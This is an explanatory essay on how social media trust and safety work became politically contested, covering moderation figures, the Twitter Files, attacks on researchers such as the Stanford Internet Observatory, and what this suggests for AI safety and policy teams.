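# The politicization of social media trust and safety, and what it predicts for AI safety teams

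## What trust and safety teams and AI safety teams do

Trust and safety is the part of an online company that writes and enforces rules against abuse of its service. Its best-known task is content moderation, which means deciding whether to remove, label, demote or leave up what users post. Companies that build AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have newer specialist teams. Their AI safety teams test and train models to prevent serious harm, misuse or loss of human control. Their AI policy teams write rules on what a model may say or be used for, or handle relations with governments.

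Between 2022 and 2025, trust and safety staff in the United States, and academics who studied the same problems, faced leaked documents, congressional subpoenas, lawsuits and presidential politics. By 2026, AI developers faced similar accusations. Which of those pressures changed the platform teams, and whether the same pressures would change teams at AI companies, depends largely on the daily work of both kinds of staff. Most of that work has little to do with the public argument about them.

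*Fighting the Forever War*, a textbook draft by Stamos, Grossman and Pfefferkorn, describes trust and safety as preventing "the technically correct use of products in a manner that causes harm". Sending a threat through a messaging app is a trust and safety problem because the sender uses the app as its engineers intended, unlike a hacker who breaks into a system to steal a database. The definition also applies beyond social media. According to TSPA's *The Purpose and Role of T&S Teams*, a guide from the field's professional association, Google's teams grew out of fights with people who gamed its search rankings, Amazon's out of fraudulent listings and Yelp's out of fake reviews.

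Trust and safety started small. A Lawfare podcast mentioned a newspaper profile of Nicole Wong, a Google lawyer known as "the decider" because she alone made so many of these decisions. Citron and Waldman (2026) write in *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* that by the mid-2010s the biggest social media companies had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors doing this work. They argue that the work has since shifted from a broad concern with healthy online spaces toward legal compliance and paperwork.

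### One reported post

Suppose a Facebook user posts a photograph of a town councilor with a caption that a neighbor reads as a threat. Facebook's response depends on a written rule. The company has public Community Standards and more detailed guidelines that reviewers use to apply them. It kept those guidelines internal until *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process* (2018).

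Software may detect the post before the neighbor does. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which European Union law requires, describes three main tools. Rate limits cap how fast an account can act, which stops bots. Matching tools recognize copies of material that Meta has already found to break its rules. Classifiers are AI models that estimate how likely a new post is to break a rule. They can then remove the post, demote it, leave it alone or send it to a human reviewer.

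If the software misses the post, the neighbor can flag it, which means reporting to the platform that it may break the rules. The platform can reject the report, and often does. In the first half of 2025, Facebook users in the EU sent about 654,000 notices of allegedly illegal content, and Meta removed or restricted something in response to roughly one in five. EU law gives priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", expert bodies appointed by national regulators, but Meta can reject those too. It removed content after 317 of the 401 trusted flagger notices it logged for Facebook, and removed nothing after another 339 that it could not assign to either Facebook or Instagram.

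The neighbor's flag then joins a queue, which software orders by severity, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to be a violation. A reviewer compares the post with the guidelines. The reviewer can pass hard cases to subject specialists or the content policy team, according to Meta's *How review teams work* (2024). People have to make more of the decisions when a rule depends on what a post means, as is often the case with threats. In early 2025, automation accounted for 99% of Facebook's spam removals in the EU, but only 11% of removals for violence and incitement and 15% for bullying.

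The reviewer may leave the post up or remove it. Meta can also demote the post so that fewer people see it, suspend the account or cut off the account's advertising income. In the EU, the company must give the user a statement of reasons. It must also send a copy to a public database, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

Platforms can also handle false claims through third-party fact-checking. Outside organizations rate posts, and the platform labels or demotes those rated false. Meta recognizes six ratings: False, Altered, Partly false, Missing context, Satire and True. A post can be demoted this way even if the user broke no rule.

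The user can appeal if the post comes down, and the neighbor can appeal if it stays up. Facebook users in the EU appealed 2.25 million removals in the first half of 2025, and Meta restored 786,000 items, or about 35 for every 100 appeals. This ratio is approximate because some restorations concern earlier appeals. A user who loses may still be able to go to the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews Meta's decisions.

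Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts enforcement precision, its measure of over-enforcement, at around 91% on Facebook in mid-2026, which implies that about 9% of enforcement actions were mistakes. If that rate had held for Facebook's removals in the EU a year earlier, about two million of them would have been wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also describes wrongful removals as less than 0.1% of everything people posted in a quarter. Critics and defenders of moderation can therefore both cite accurate figures, because the first is a share of enforcement actions and the second is a share of all posts.

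Teams handle serious crime differently, as Stamos and colleagues illustrate with an invented platform called SnickSnack. During a routine quality check, a manager notices a dozen seemingly unrelated accounts posting similar videos of dancing children. An investigator traces them to one phone, gets permission to read the private messages and finds the owner hinting at sexual contact with the children and, in at least one conversation, discussing a price. A company lawyer reports the case to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, as US law requires, and contacts the FBI, which returns with a search warrant. Regular contact with government is part of the job, so a log of such contacts is not in itself evidence of censorship.

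### What most of the work concerns

Most trust and safety work is tedious or disturbing. Spam made up 46% of the 23.8 million items of ordinary user content that Facebook removed in the EU in the first half of 2025, and nudity was the next largest category. Worldwide, Meta removed 1.1 billion fake accounts from Facebook in the last quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Scam Protection Center* (2026). It removed more than 159 million scam ads that year, and in the last quarter it sent over 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

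Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives a fuller breakdown for a smaller company. Snap took 10.5 million enforcement actions on Snapchat in the second half of 2025, including 5.8 million for sexual content, 1.3 million for child sexual exploitation, 1.1 million for drugs and 637,000 for harassment. False information led to 5,233 actions, or one in two thousand. Users flagged false information 795,267 times, so Snap acted on fewer than 1% of those flags, compared with about half of the flags for sexual content. BOL News' *TikTok updates users on policy enforcement in Q4 2025 results* reports that misinformation made up 1.6% of the videos TikTok removed in the last quarter of 2025.

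None of these tallies has a separate category for political speech, so estimating its share takes some guesswork. On Facebook, removals of political speech most likely fall under hateful conduct, violence and incitement, and dangerous individuals and organizations. Together, these categories accounted for 2.1 million removals in the EU figures, about 9% of the total. Many of those posts were presumably slurs or threats with no political content, so the political share is probably below 9%.

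Meta also demotes posts, and the critics have a point about demotions. Fact-checked misinformation accounted for 9.0 million of the roughly 10.2 million demotions that Meta listed for Facebook in the EU. Automated systems carried out 7.0 million of them, probably by applying a fact-checker's rating to copies of the same claim. Users appealed about 208,000 and won 9,303. That low success rate could mean that the ratings were sound, or that Meta seldom questions its fact-checkers. The misinformation demotions must include health hoaxes and doctored photographs as well as political posts. Still, the spam totals will do little to reassure someone who believes that fact-checkers lean to one side.

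All of these numbers come from the companies, and a company's own figures sometimes conflict. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 with their entries in the EU database. Excluding ads, YouTube reported 30 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms of service, but the database held 170,000.

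In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) had earlier examined 1.58 billion database entries from the eight months around the June 2024 European Parliament elections. They found no meaningful change in enforcement around the vote. The clearest exception came in September, when LinkedIn acted in a burst against comments containing election misinformation, about 45 days after users had posted them. But the platforms filed an average of about 41% of their actions under a catch-all label, "scope of platform service", and Tessa and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed a real shift.

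### How the political part became contested

The 2016 US presidential election made that small part important. In September 2017 Facebook disclosed that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda operation, had run hundreds of fake accounts and spent about $100,000 on ads. The operation had used Facebook as designed rather than hacking it, so the problem belonged to trust and safety. Stamos, then the company's chief security officer, recalls that one board member, a former chief of staff to Bill Clinton, immediately understood how Democrats would react. Democrats then pressed the platforms to remove more content.

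Covid widened the dispute because the companies extended their rules in 2020 to false claims about the virus, and later about vaccines, while official advice was changing. Reviewers were working from home, and Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes automated systems as even more important in those months. Republicans, meanwhile, pressed the companies to remove less and accused them of suppressing conservative opinion. Their leading examples became Twitter's decisions to block a newspaper story about Joe Biden's son in 2020 and to ban President Trump in 2021. One decision about a president can matter more politically than ten million about spam. By 2022 no level of removal would have satisfied both parties.

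Much of the legal fight that followed concerns jawboning, which is informal government pressure on a private company to change what speech it carries. Examples include a phone call from an official or a public threat of regulation. A formal order, by contrast, has legal force and leaves a record. Meta counted 1,965 orders from EU authorities to act against illegal content on Facebook in the first half of 2025, and filed none of them under misinformation. That count excludes informal requests. In the United States, the First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so a platform may choose to remove lawful speech, but officials may not coerce it into doing so.

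A user who sues officials over such pressure must also have standing, which means showing an injury that is traceable to the defendant and that a court can remedy. This is hard to show when the platform had its own rule against the post, used its own software to find such posts and often rejected flags, because it might well have removed the post without any contact from the government.

### The corresponding jobs at an AI developer

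Misuse prevention is the AI safety job closest to content moderation, and some of the same people have done both. Dave Willner, for example, helped write Facebook's earliest content policies and later headed trust and safety at OpenAI, according to the introduction to him in *Moderating AI and Moderating with AI*. As in moderation, staff write usage rules, classifiers scan what users ask and what the model answers, people review suspicious accounts, and the company refuses requests or bans users. AI companies can also repeat moderation's early errors. Tech Policy Press' *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* describes how early moderation teams did not always consider cultural context when building their systems, and so enforced too much in some places and too little in others. Unlike posts on Twitter, conversations with a chatbot are usually private, so a banned user loses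 a tool rather than an audience.

Some staff at AI companies write rules for how a model should answer political questions, such as a question about abortion or a request to compare two candidates. These rules resemble a platform's content policy, but they govern the output of the company's own product rather than users' posts. An AI developer accused of bias can't simply intervene less, as a platform can by leaving more posts up, because the model has to produce something and even a refusal can look partisan. Of all the jobs at an AI company, writing these rules seems the most exposed to the complaints that Republicans and Democrats made about social media.

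Catastrophic-risk testing has much less in common with moderation. Before a release, testers measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network, and managers compare the results with thresholds the company set in advance. The testers aren't judging a user's speech, so there is no user to appeal the decision. Opposition is more likely to come from a colleague who wants to ship the product. Platform teams face that conflict too. In the textbook's fictional case, SnickSnack launches its video feature before the safety staff feel ready because the chief executive has timed the launch for a call with investors.

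Part of this testing is red-teaming, in which people play the attacker and try to get past a model's safeguards. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) compares red-teaming with moderation in terms of labor arrangements and the psychological effects on the people who do the work.

Alignment research is even less like trust and safety work. It studies how to make a model pursue the goals its developers intended, even when the model has no sign that anyone is watching, and how to detect when it does something else. Researchers run experiments on models, and the work has little to do with users' opinions. A politician could still attack the researchers over their funding or their influence on regulation, but would struggle to find someone to testify to a committee that the research had silenced them.

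Both industries employ government relations staff. At an AI developer, they may discuss test results with officials as well as argue over proposed laws, which gives the company's critics more to object to than a list of flagged posts. The two professions also differ in how much they say in public. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* describes a 2025 industry conference where panels covered deepfakes, age checks and moderators' mental health, but hardly discussed the political attack on the field. Many AI safety researchers, by contrast, publish and campaign under their own names, which wins them allies but also gives opponents a long record of opinions to quote.

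## The Twitter Files, 2022 to 2023

Platform moderators had given their opponents much less to quote, because they argued mostly in company email and chat. Elon Musk gained control of Twitter's internal messages when he bought the company on October 27, 2022. About a month later, he began giving some of them to journalists he had chosen. They published their findings on Twitter as the Twitter Files, in about twenty threads between December 2022 and March 2023.

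Musk first gave the documents to two independent journalists, Matt Taibbi and Bari Weiss. Michael Shellenberger, Lee Fang, David Zweig and Alex Berenson later wrote threads too. Fox News reported that Taibbi told his subscribers he had accepted "certain conditions" in exchange for the story, without saying what they were. Weiss said her only condition was to publish first on Twitter. Musk said he had not read the documents before handing them over. But he did help choose what the journalists saw. According to a Kurt Wagner report that the blogger Dissent (2022) excerpted in *Twitter Files*, Musk told Twitter's new head of trust and safety to supply screenshots of users' accounts.

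At first James Baker, Twitter's deputy general counsel and previously the FBI's top lawyer, was also reviewing the material. Musk fired him on December 6 over his part in vetting the early batches. Baker later denied under oath that he had destroyed or improperly suppressed anything. Jack Dorsey, Twitter's co-founder and former chief executive, urged Musk to publish everything at once so that more people could interpret it, but Musk kept to selected releases. Selected releases can prove that someone wrote a particular message, but they are much weaker evidence of how often something happened or whether Twitter treated the other side the same way.

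### The laptop story

On October 14, 2020, about three weeks before the presidential election, the New York Post published a story based on emails from a laptop that had belonged to Joe Biden's son Hunter. Twitter blocked links to the story, even in private messages, and locked the newspaper's account. The company relied on a 2018 rule against distributing hacked material, which it had written to prevent a repeat of 2016, when Russian military intelligence stole and leaked Democrats' emails.

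Taibbi's first thread showed that staff doubted the rule applied. Racket News' *Capsule Summaries of all Twitter Files Threads to Date* (2023), Taibbi's own guide to the series, reports that one communications official asked whether Twitter could "truthfully claim" that its policy covered the story. More messages came out at a February 2023 hearing, transcribed in the House Oversight Committee's *Protecting Speech from Government Interference and Social Media Bias, Part I* (2023). At 8:51 that morning Yoel Roth, who then ran the team responsible for election security, wrote that the story did not clearly break the hacking rule or any other. At 10:12 he wrote that experts thought it looked a lot like a hack-and-leak operation. Roth testified that, as he remembered it, the experts were cybersecurity specialists posting their views on Twitter.

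In his written testimony, *Statement of Yoel Roth, PhD* (2023), Roth recalled recommending that Twitter only stop its algorithms from promoting the story. The hacking rule had no such option, so the company blocked the links. Vijaya Gadde, the chief legal officer, testified that she had approved the decision. Twitter changed the rule within a day but kept the Post locked out for two weeks because the newspaper refused to delete its original tweets. Roth and Dorsey have both called the block a mistake.

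Musk claimed that Twitter had acted under government orders, but Taibbi, who had seen the documents, reported no evidence of government involvement in the decision. In another exchange, an email listed five tweets for review "from the Biden team", and a colleague replied that staff had "handled these". Musk called this a violation of the First Amendment, but Trump was president at the time and Biden's campaign was not part of the government. Taibbi had not said what the tweets contained. ProMarket's *What's in the Twitter Files* (2023) explains that web archives later showed that four of the five contained nude images, purportedly of Hunter Biden, which Twitter's rules banned.

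Shellenberger made a more careful argument about the FBI. Federal agencies had warned the platforms for months to expect a hack-and-leak operation, probably in October. The FBI had held the laptop since December 2019, and the evening before the story appeared, one of its agents sent Roth ten documents. At the hearing, Roth told Representative Jim Jordan, a Republican, that the documents had nothing to do with Hunter Biden and that no one in government had told him the story was fake or hacked. Jordan still concluded that the FBI had "played" Twitter. The warnings may well have made Twitter's staff quicker to suspect Russia, but they had been expecting a repeat of 2016 anyway, and nobody has produced an instruction to suppress the story.

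### Visibility limits and the Trump ban

Weiss's first thread revealed tags that Twitter staff could attach to an account to limit its reach. Jay Bhattacharya, a Stanford professor who opposed Covid lockdowns, had a "Trends Blacklist" tag. Dan Bongino, a conservative radio host, had "Search Blacklist", and the activist Charlie Kirk had "Do Not Amplify". Twitter called the practice visibility filtering. It had always denied "shadow banning", which it defined as hiding posts from everyone except their author. The denial may have been accurate by that definition, but most users would have understood the term to cover what Weiss found. James Comer, the committee's Republican chairman, pointed out that Dorsey had repeated the denial to Congress in 2018.

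Weiss presented the tags as evidence of political bias. She did not report how many accounts had them or what share were conservative, so her thread does not show whether Twitter treated the right more harshly. One of her own examples complicates the claim, because Libs of TikTok, a right-wing account that Twitter had suspended several times, had a tag that required staff to consult a group of senior executives before taking action. In a 2023 New York Times essay, available on Portside as *Trump Attacked Me. Then Musk Did. It Wasn’t an Accident*, Roth describes that kind of deference as a way to avoid hostile press coverage and hearings.

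Three threads covered Twitter's suspension of Donald Trump on January 8, 2021, two days after his supporters attacked the Capitol. That morning, Trump had praised the "American Patriots" who voted for him in one tweet and announced in another that he would not attend Biden's inauguration. The employees who first reviewed the tweets found no violation, and one wrote that it would be hard to call them incitement. Gadde then suggested that the tweets might be coded encouragement of further violence. Another team agreed, reading "American Patriots" as a reference to the rioters, and Twitter banned Trump for glorifying violence.

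Shellenberger argued that Twitter had adjusted its rules to fit a ban. Taibbi said in March 2023 that the company had moved from rules to arbitrary judgment, because reviewers could now consider the context around an account and even who followed it. The messages considerably support both claims. A few hours after reviewers applied the written rule and reached one answer, executives under pressure from angry staff reached a different one.

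Twitter had also bent its rules in Trump's favor. Anika Collier Navaroli, formerly a senior member of its US safety policy team, gave the hearing an example from July 2019, when Trump suggested that four Democratic congresswomen should "go back" to the places they came from. Twitter's guidance listed that phrase as an example of abuse against immigrants, so Navaroli's team found a violation. Her superior, Del Harvey, overruled the team, and Twitter removed the phrase from the guidance within a day or two. According to Roth, Dorsey also rejected the trust and safety team's recommendation to ban Trump on January 6 and gave Trump a 12-hour timeout instead.

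Twitter's executives therefore made exceptions in Trump's favor for years before making one against him. This is good evidence that they were inconsistent, but much weaker evidence that they were steadily biased against conservatives. In *Free Speech for Whom?*, the law professor Jonathan Turley (2023) found it chilling that Navaroli described Twitter's standard as "nuanced". Her account of the "go back" rule arguably strengthens his complaint, even though she wanted Twitter to remove more.

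### The FBI and other agencies

Taibbi called his December 16 thread "Twitter, the FBI Subsidiary", and in an accompanying post he described a "master-canine relationship" between the two (Taibbi, 2022). His documents showed FBI agents regularly sending Twitter lists of posts and accounts that might break its rules, including one list of 207 tweets. Some of the accounts belonged to Americans with few followers who were plainly joking, including a woman who claimed to be a ballot counter and threatened to ignore the votes of people without masks.

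Roth answered in detail in an essay for the Knight Institute (2023), a free-speech center at Columbia University. According to the Files, he and the FBI exchanged more than 150 emails over almost three years. A typical email listed accounts that "may potentially constitute violations" of Twitter's terms and left any action to the company. Platforms acted on only about half of the FBI's reports. Roth also turned down a request, apparently from the National Security Agency, to change Twitter's terms so that a contractor could collect its data. But he told Congress that searching for minor domestic posts was a poor use of the FBI's time.

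A rejection rate of one half is hard to reconcile with the word "subsidiary". It also means that Twitter and other platforms acted on many posts that a law enforcement agency had flagged, and the people who wrote them had no way of knowing about the flags. The federal appeals court in the case that became *Murthy v. Missouri* thought that flags from the FBI could be coercive even without a stated threat.

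Other threads covered the military and intelligence agencies. Fang found that Twitter had protected 52 Arabic-language accounts that the US military used to spread its messages, although the company had told Congress that it did not allow covert state-backed operations. Taibbi found that Twitter's internal guidance from late 2017 was to remove any account that US intelligence identified as part of a state-sponsored cyber operation, while in public the company promised to remove content only at its "sole discretion".

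Politicians and government officials also sent Twitter requests. By Taibbi's account, the office of Adam Schiff, a Democratic congressman, asked Twitter to suspend a journalist, and a Republican official at the State Department sent it the names of 14 Americans. Navaroli testified that the Trump White House had asked Twitter to remove a tweet in which the television personality Chrissy Teigen insulted the president. Twitter left the tweet up. Zweig found notes in which Twitter staff who had met Biden administration officials described them as "very angry" that the company had not banned more accounts for posts about Covid.

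The Covid notes come closer to jawboning than the FBI's lists do. An official who is angry about a company's decisions and whose administration can propose new regulation doesn't need to spell out a threat. In the Knight essay, Roth calls jawboning a "clear and present problem" and cites internal Facebook documents as evidence that the executive branch had coerced that company.

### What critics and Twitter's lawyers made of it

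The best argument for publishing the Files is that Twitter's public statements had misled users about matters they cared about. Twitter had denied shadow banning while secretly limiting accounts, and it had protected a covert state operation despite publicly opposing them. It had also blocked a newspaper under a rule its own staff doubted. Users had no way to find any of this out. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, had privately warned Gadde about the laptop decision in 2020, so the concern was not confined to one party.

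Critics also had reason to worry about who was making the decisions. According to one of the threads, 96% of Twitter employees' political donations went to Democrats in 2018, 98% in 2020 and 99% in 2022. These figures suggest that a mistake at conservatives' expense would have met little resistance inside the company, though they don't prove that any particular decision was biased. Taibbi acknowledged that both parties could get requests to Twitter's moderators, but argued that Democrats knew more people to ask. Roth told the committee that Twitter's government relations staff, who handled such requests, had no power over enforcement. He conceded that outsiders had no way to know this, and that people "reasonably assume" there is room for abuse when a company is not transparent.

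The most damaging reply to the larger claims came from Twitter itself, seven months after Musk bought it. Trump and other banned users had sued the company over their suspensions, and after a judge dismissed the case in 2022, they tried to reopen it using the Files. According to CNN (2023), Twitter's lawyers argued that the FBI's messages were not coercion because they contained no "specific government demand to remove content", let alone a threat of punishment. They added that nothing in the new material showed an official compelling, or even discussing, action against any of the plaintiffs.

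According to an internal email, Twitter had collected $3,415,323 from the FBI since October 2019. Musk announced that the government "paid Twitter millions of dollars to censor info from the public", and Comer repeated a version of this at the hearing. Twitter's lawyers said that the payments reimbursed the company for the cost of answering legal demands for user data, as federal law allows, and had nothing to do with moderation.

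Musk controlled both Twitter and the archive and had strong political reasons to prefer the opposite argument, although the lawyers were arguing for their client and Twitter wanted to avoid an expensive lawsuit. When Trump appealed, his lawyers alleged an "unlawful government-Twitter partnership", as MediaPost's *Twitter Was 'Censorship Proxy' For Government, Trump Tells Court* reported. In August 2024 Twitter was still arguing that the suspensions were not government action, according to Law360's *Twitter* (2024). The filings do not refute all of the critics' case, because the lawyers were addressing a legal test for coercion and did not need to defend Twitter's judgment or candor.

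The hearing concentrated on four former Twitter employees, but there was more agreement than it suggested that the remedy should address government officials. In *House Oversight Committee Is Fighting Twitter Censorship the Wrong Way*, Robby Soave (2023) argued from a libertarian position that Congress should pursue the officials who had pressed the platforms. The digital rights group EFF, which sided with Twitter in Trump's lawsuit, also thought that concerns about coercion were usually best directed at the government. Baker advised the committee to start with limits on officials, and Roth praised the aim of Comer's own bill to restrict them.

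### How messages became evidence of motive

It did so partly because of the kind of evidence Musk had released. A platform's public notice gives the rule and the result, while its internal chat also includes named employees' doubts, jokes and half-formed arguments behind the result. If an employee doubted that a rule applied and the company enforced it anyway, a critic can infer that the rule was a pretext, but people also express doubts when they are honestly trying to decide a hard case. To tell the two apart, a reader would need to see how the same people handled similar posts from the left, and the Files offered few such comparisons.

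Jokes were even easier to present as evidence. At the hearing, Representative Russell Fry displayed a message Roth had sent a colleague saying he was "definitely not meeting with the FBI". Roth explained that he had been joking about having to make his calendar private after another employee accidentally joined one of the FBI meetings. Comer read an old tweet by Roth that referred to "actual Nazis in the White House", and asked whether he thought all conservatives were Nazis. Roth said he did not and that he regretted the language. The tweet is fair evidence of his politics, but the decision under investigation was to block the laptop story, and he had recommended against that.

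The archive also contained evidence against the picture of Roth as a man looking for excuses to silence the right. In 2017 and 2018, many news organizations relied on Hamilton 68, a public dashboard that claimed to track accounts linked to Russian influence. Roth worked out which accounts it was following, found that many belonged to genuine right-leaning users, and urged Twitter to expose it. He warned that the dashboard would lead people to accuse conservatives of being Russian. Taibbi published Roth's messages about it in January 2023, in an attack on the dashboard and the press.

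The former employees could not fill in the context either. Roth and Baker both testified without access to their Twitter email, and Baker said that confidentiality duties limited his answers. Musk could have supplied the surrounding messages, but he was not a witness. In a press release that day, *The Cover Up* (2023), the House Oversight Committee's Republican majority announced that Twitter had worked closely with the federal government to monitor and censor Americans.

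### The "censorship industrial complex"

Until March 2023, the accusations were mainly against Twitter's executives and the FBI. They then widened to include people who had never worked for either. *Matt Taibbi and Mike Benz* (DiResta, 2026), a transcript of a live Twitter conversation on March 2, 2023, records an early step in this change. Renée DiResta, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, was one of the people the two men discussed, so she had a stake in publishing it. Taibbi said he was trying to map a "huge network" of government agencies and groups they funded. Benz, a former State Department official, joined the conversation and told Taibbi he had the missing pieces. Taibbi answered that Benz could be "invaluable" to the project.

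Benz then linked DiResta to several institutions. She had worked at New Knowledge, a company whose staff had run a deceptive online campaign in the 2017 Alabama Senate race. She later moved to Stanford, which helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, a project that reported election falsehoods to platforms. Benz claimed that the Department of Homeland Security had "deputized" the Partnership to flag Americans' posts.

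A week later Taibbi and Shellenberger testified to a House subcommittee. Shellenberger named the network in the title of his written testimony, *The Censorship Industrial Complex* (2023), adapting President Eisenhower's 1961 warning about a "military-industrial complex". He defined the censorship complex as a network of "ideologically-aligned governmental, NGO, and academic institutions" that used censorship to protect their own interests. He listed federal agencies, two universities, a think tank's research lab, private firms and individuals, including DiResta, her Stanford colleague Alex Stamos and a threat investigator at Facebook. He also counted 64 National Science Foundation grants, worth $31.8 million, for research on countering misinformation.

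Some of this deserved scrutiny. Federal money was supporting work on how to identify and correct false claims by Americans, and a taxpayer might reasonably ask who decides which claims are false. Shellenberger acknowledged that he did not know how much of the activity was coordinated beyond what he had documented, and he accepted that companies may legally moderate their services. He called for Congress to cut off the funding. He also proposed immediate disclosure of officials' conversations with platforms about moderation, which is close to the transparency Roth had asked for a month earlier.

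The definition was the weak point because it required only that the institutions shared an ideology. A researcher could not rebut the charge by showing that she had never taken orders from an official or removed a post. The definition also allowed employment history to count as evidence. Shellenberger introduced DiResta as research director of the company behind the Alabama campaign, without alleging that she had taken part in it. A Twitter manager who deleted posts, an academic who studied them and an agency that funded the academic had different powers, but grouping them under one phrase made each answerable for what the others did.

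Shellenberger's account of who belonged to the complex broadened during 2023. In March he had mostly described social media companies as targets of pressure, though his list included some of their staff. By November, *The Censorship-Industrial Complex, Part 2* (Shellenberger, 2023) counted "Big Tech media platforms" among the members that had "conspired" to censor. Between the two, his Senate testimony (Shellenberger, 2023) included a section on AI and the complex, an early sign that the argument would extend to AI. The phrase was still in use two years later, when the journalist Ben Weingarten (2025) told senators that the complex reflected a belief that the state and its favored experts "know best".

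### What happened to the staff

Roth had been through a smaller version of this in May 2020, when his team put a fact-checking label on one of Trump's tweets about mail-in voting. The next morning, White House adviser Kellyanne Conway publicly named Roth. The New York Post then put his old tweets mocking Republicans on its cover, and Trump called him a "hater". Months of threats followed. According to Roth, dozens of people worked on decisions like that one, but the public now had a single person to blame.

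Musk defended Roth while Roth still worked at Twitter. Roth resigned in November 2022 and criticized his former employer in print. The first thread of the Files appeared about two weeks later. Musk then posted a passage from Roth's doctoral dissertation out of context and falsely suggested that Roth condoned the sexualization of children. Within days, threats drove Roth from his home, according to a CNN report that The Advocate (2022) carried. The Daily Mail published where he lived, and he and his husband eventually sold the house. He later described living with armed guards outside and moving repeatedly.

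Junior employees suffered as well, including some with no say over policy. The early threads showed staff names and some email addresses, which Musk admitted was a mistake. Roth testified that strangers had published the personal details of employees as far away as Manila and threatened their families, and that some employees had been treated as badly as he had or worse. Dorsey conceded that Twitter had made mistakes but condemned the attacks on his former staff as dangerous.

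Roth believes the intimidation had a purpose and that it worked. He argues that the 2020 attacks made Twitter's leaders more reluctant to act against Trump, and cites Dorsey's refusal to ban him on January 6. This argument rests on an inference about Dorsey's reasons, and Twitter did ban Trump two days later. Roth's evidence from India is more direct. After police visited Twitter's offices and an employee's home there in 2021, executives began to require top-level approval for any sensitive decision in the country. Twitter's lawyers also warned that its Indian staff could face sedition charges if the company exposed a propaganda campaign run by part of the Indian military. Twitter waited more than a year to disclose the campaign, and then did not say who was responsible.

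## Subpoenas, lawsuits and the wind-down of the Stanford Internet Observatory

Unlike Roth, the academics whom Benz and Shellenberger added to the story could not remove posts. The case against them depended on what they had sent to the platforms and how closely they had worked with federal officials.

Most of the evidence concerns two projects co-led by the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that Alex Stamos founded in 2019. The Election Integrity Partnership tracked misleading claims about voting in the 2020 US election, and the Virality Project tracked rumors about Covid vaccines in 2021. The observatory's partners in the election project were the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, the analysis company Graphika and a research lab at the Atlantic Council, a think tank.

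### How the Election Integrity Partnership handled a rumor

The Election Integrity Partnership's final report, *The Long Fuse* (2021), describes how the project organized its work into tickets, which were case files in ordinary project-management software. Each could cover one post or hundreds of links. The Partnership's analysts, many of them students, opened 79% of the tickets. Another 16% came from the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that passed on reports from state and local election officials. The remaining sources included the State Department's Global Engagement Center, the Democratic National Committee and the NAACP. DiResta, who helped lead the project, says it also invited tips from the Republican National Committee, but the report does not list the committee among the groups that sent any.

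An analyst first decided whether the claim was in scope. The Partnership covered false information about how to vote, attempts to scare people away from the polls, encouragement of fraud, and unsupported claims that the results were illegitimate. Attacks on a candidate's character were out of scope. If a claim was in scope, the analyst archived the posts, looked for an existing fact-check and rated the severity. A more senior analyst could then trace where the claim had started and how it was spreading. Finally, a manager decided whether to alert a platform, ask an election official, publish something or keep watching. Under the project's rules, staff added a platform to a ticket only if a post seemed to break that platform's published policies.

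On October 13, 2020, for example, a civil society group reported a well-meant but misleading Facebook post about marks on ballots. The advice was wrong in some states, and people were copying it across Facebook. An analyst found the same text on other platforms, and a colleague tagged Facebook and Twitter so that each could check the post against its own rules. A manager also told the Center for Internet Security, which could warn election officials. The analysts closed the ticket once the platforms replied.

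Between September 3 and November 19, the Partnership processed 639 in-scope tickets, 72% of which concerned claims that undermined the results. Analysts tagged an outside organization in 363 of the 639, either to report a post or only to share information. They tagged Twitter in 220 tickets, Facebook in 158, Google in 46 and TikTok in 40, and each company replied to at least three-quarters of the tickets in which it was tagged.

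A reply meant only that the company was looking into the ticket. On December 7, the Partnership ran software that visited 4,832 links from the tickets to check what the platforms had done. Platforms had labeled 21% of the links and put a warning screen over 1%. Another 13% no longer led to a post because the platform or the user had removed it. The software found no action on the other 65%, although it could not detect demotions.

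With an action rate of 35%, platforms were far from complying automatically, but the rate is higher than the one in five user notices that Facebook acted on in the EU. The comparison is rough because the rules and the kinds of post differ, but platforms probably took the tickets more seriously than an ordinary user's flag. An ordinary user could not take a complaint directly to a Twitter employee and usually get an answer.

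In *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court*, DiResta (2026) writes that the posts that came down were almost all threats of violence, phishing and fake official accounts. The project's own figures only partly support this. Platforms were most likely to remove those kinds of content, but about half of the links with unfounded claims about rejected ballots had also disappeared, and some of the people who posted them presumably believed the claims.

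### The 22 million tweets

The best-known accusation was that the Partnership had censored 22 million tweets. DiResta traces the claim to Benz, who began writing about the project in late 2022. In December 2023 the Senate Commerce Committee (2023) published a letter to the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps protect elections from hackers. According to the letter, the Partnership had "successfully coerced" companies into reviewing millions of tweets with the agency's help.

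The number in the Partnership's report, 21,897,364, is a count of tweets related to 153 of the rumors its researchers had tracked. During the election, they collected 859 million tweets that matched terms such as "vote" or the names of contested places, and they picked out the related ones after their live monitoring ended on November 30. About 68% of those came from keyword searches, so the total includes tweets correcting a rumor as well as tweets spreading it. The researchers wanted to measure how widely each rumor had spread, and they did not send this collection to Twitter for review.

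| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 859 million | Election-related tweets that the researchers collected |
| 21.9 million | Tweets, retweets and replies connected to 153 rumors, counted after the election |
| 4,832 | Links from the tickets, across all platforms |
| 2,890 | Tweets that the Partnership identified as possible violations of Twitter's rules |
| About 630 | Links that no longer led to a post on December 7, 2020, across all platforms |

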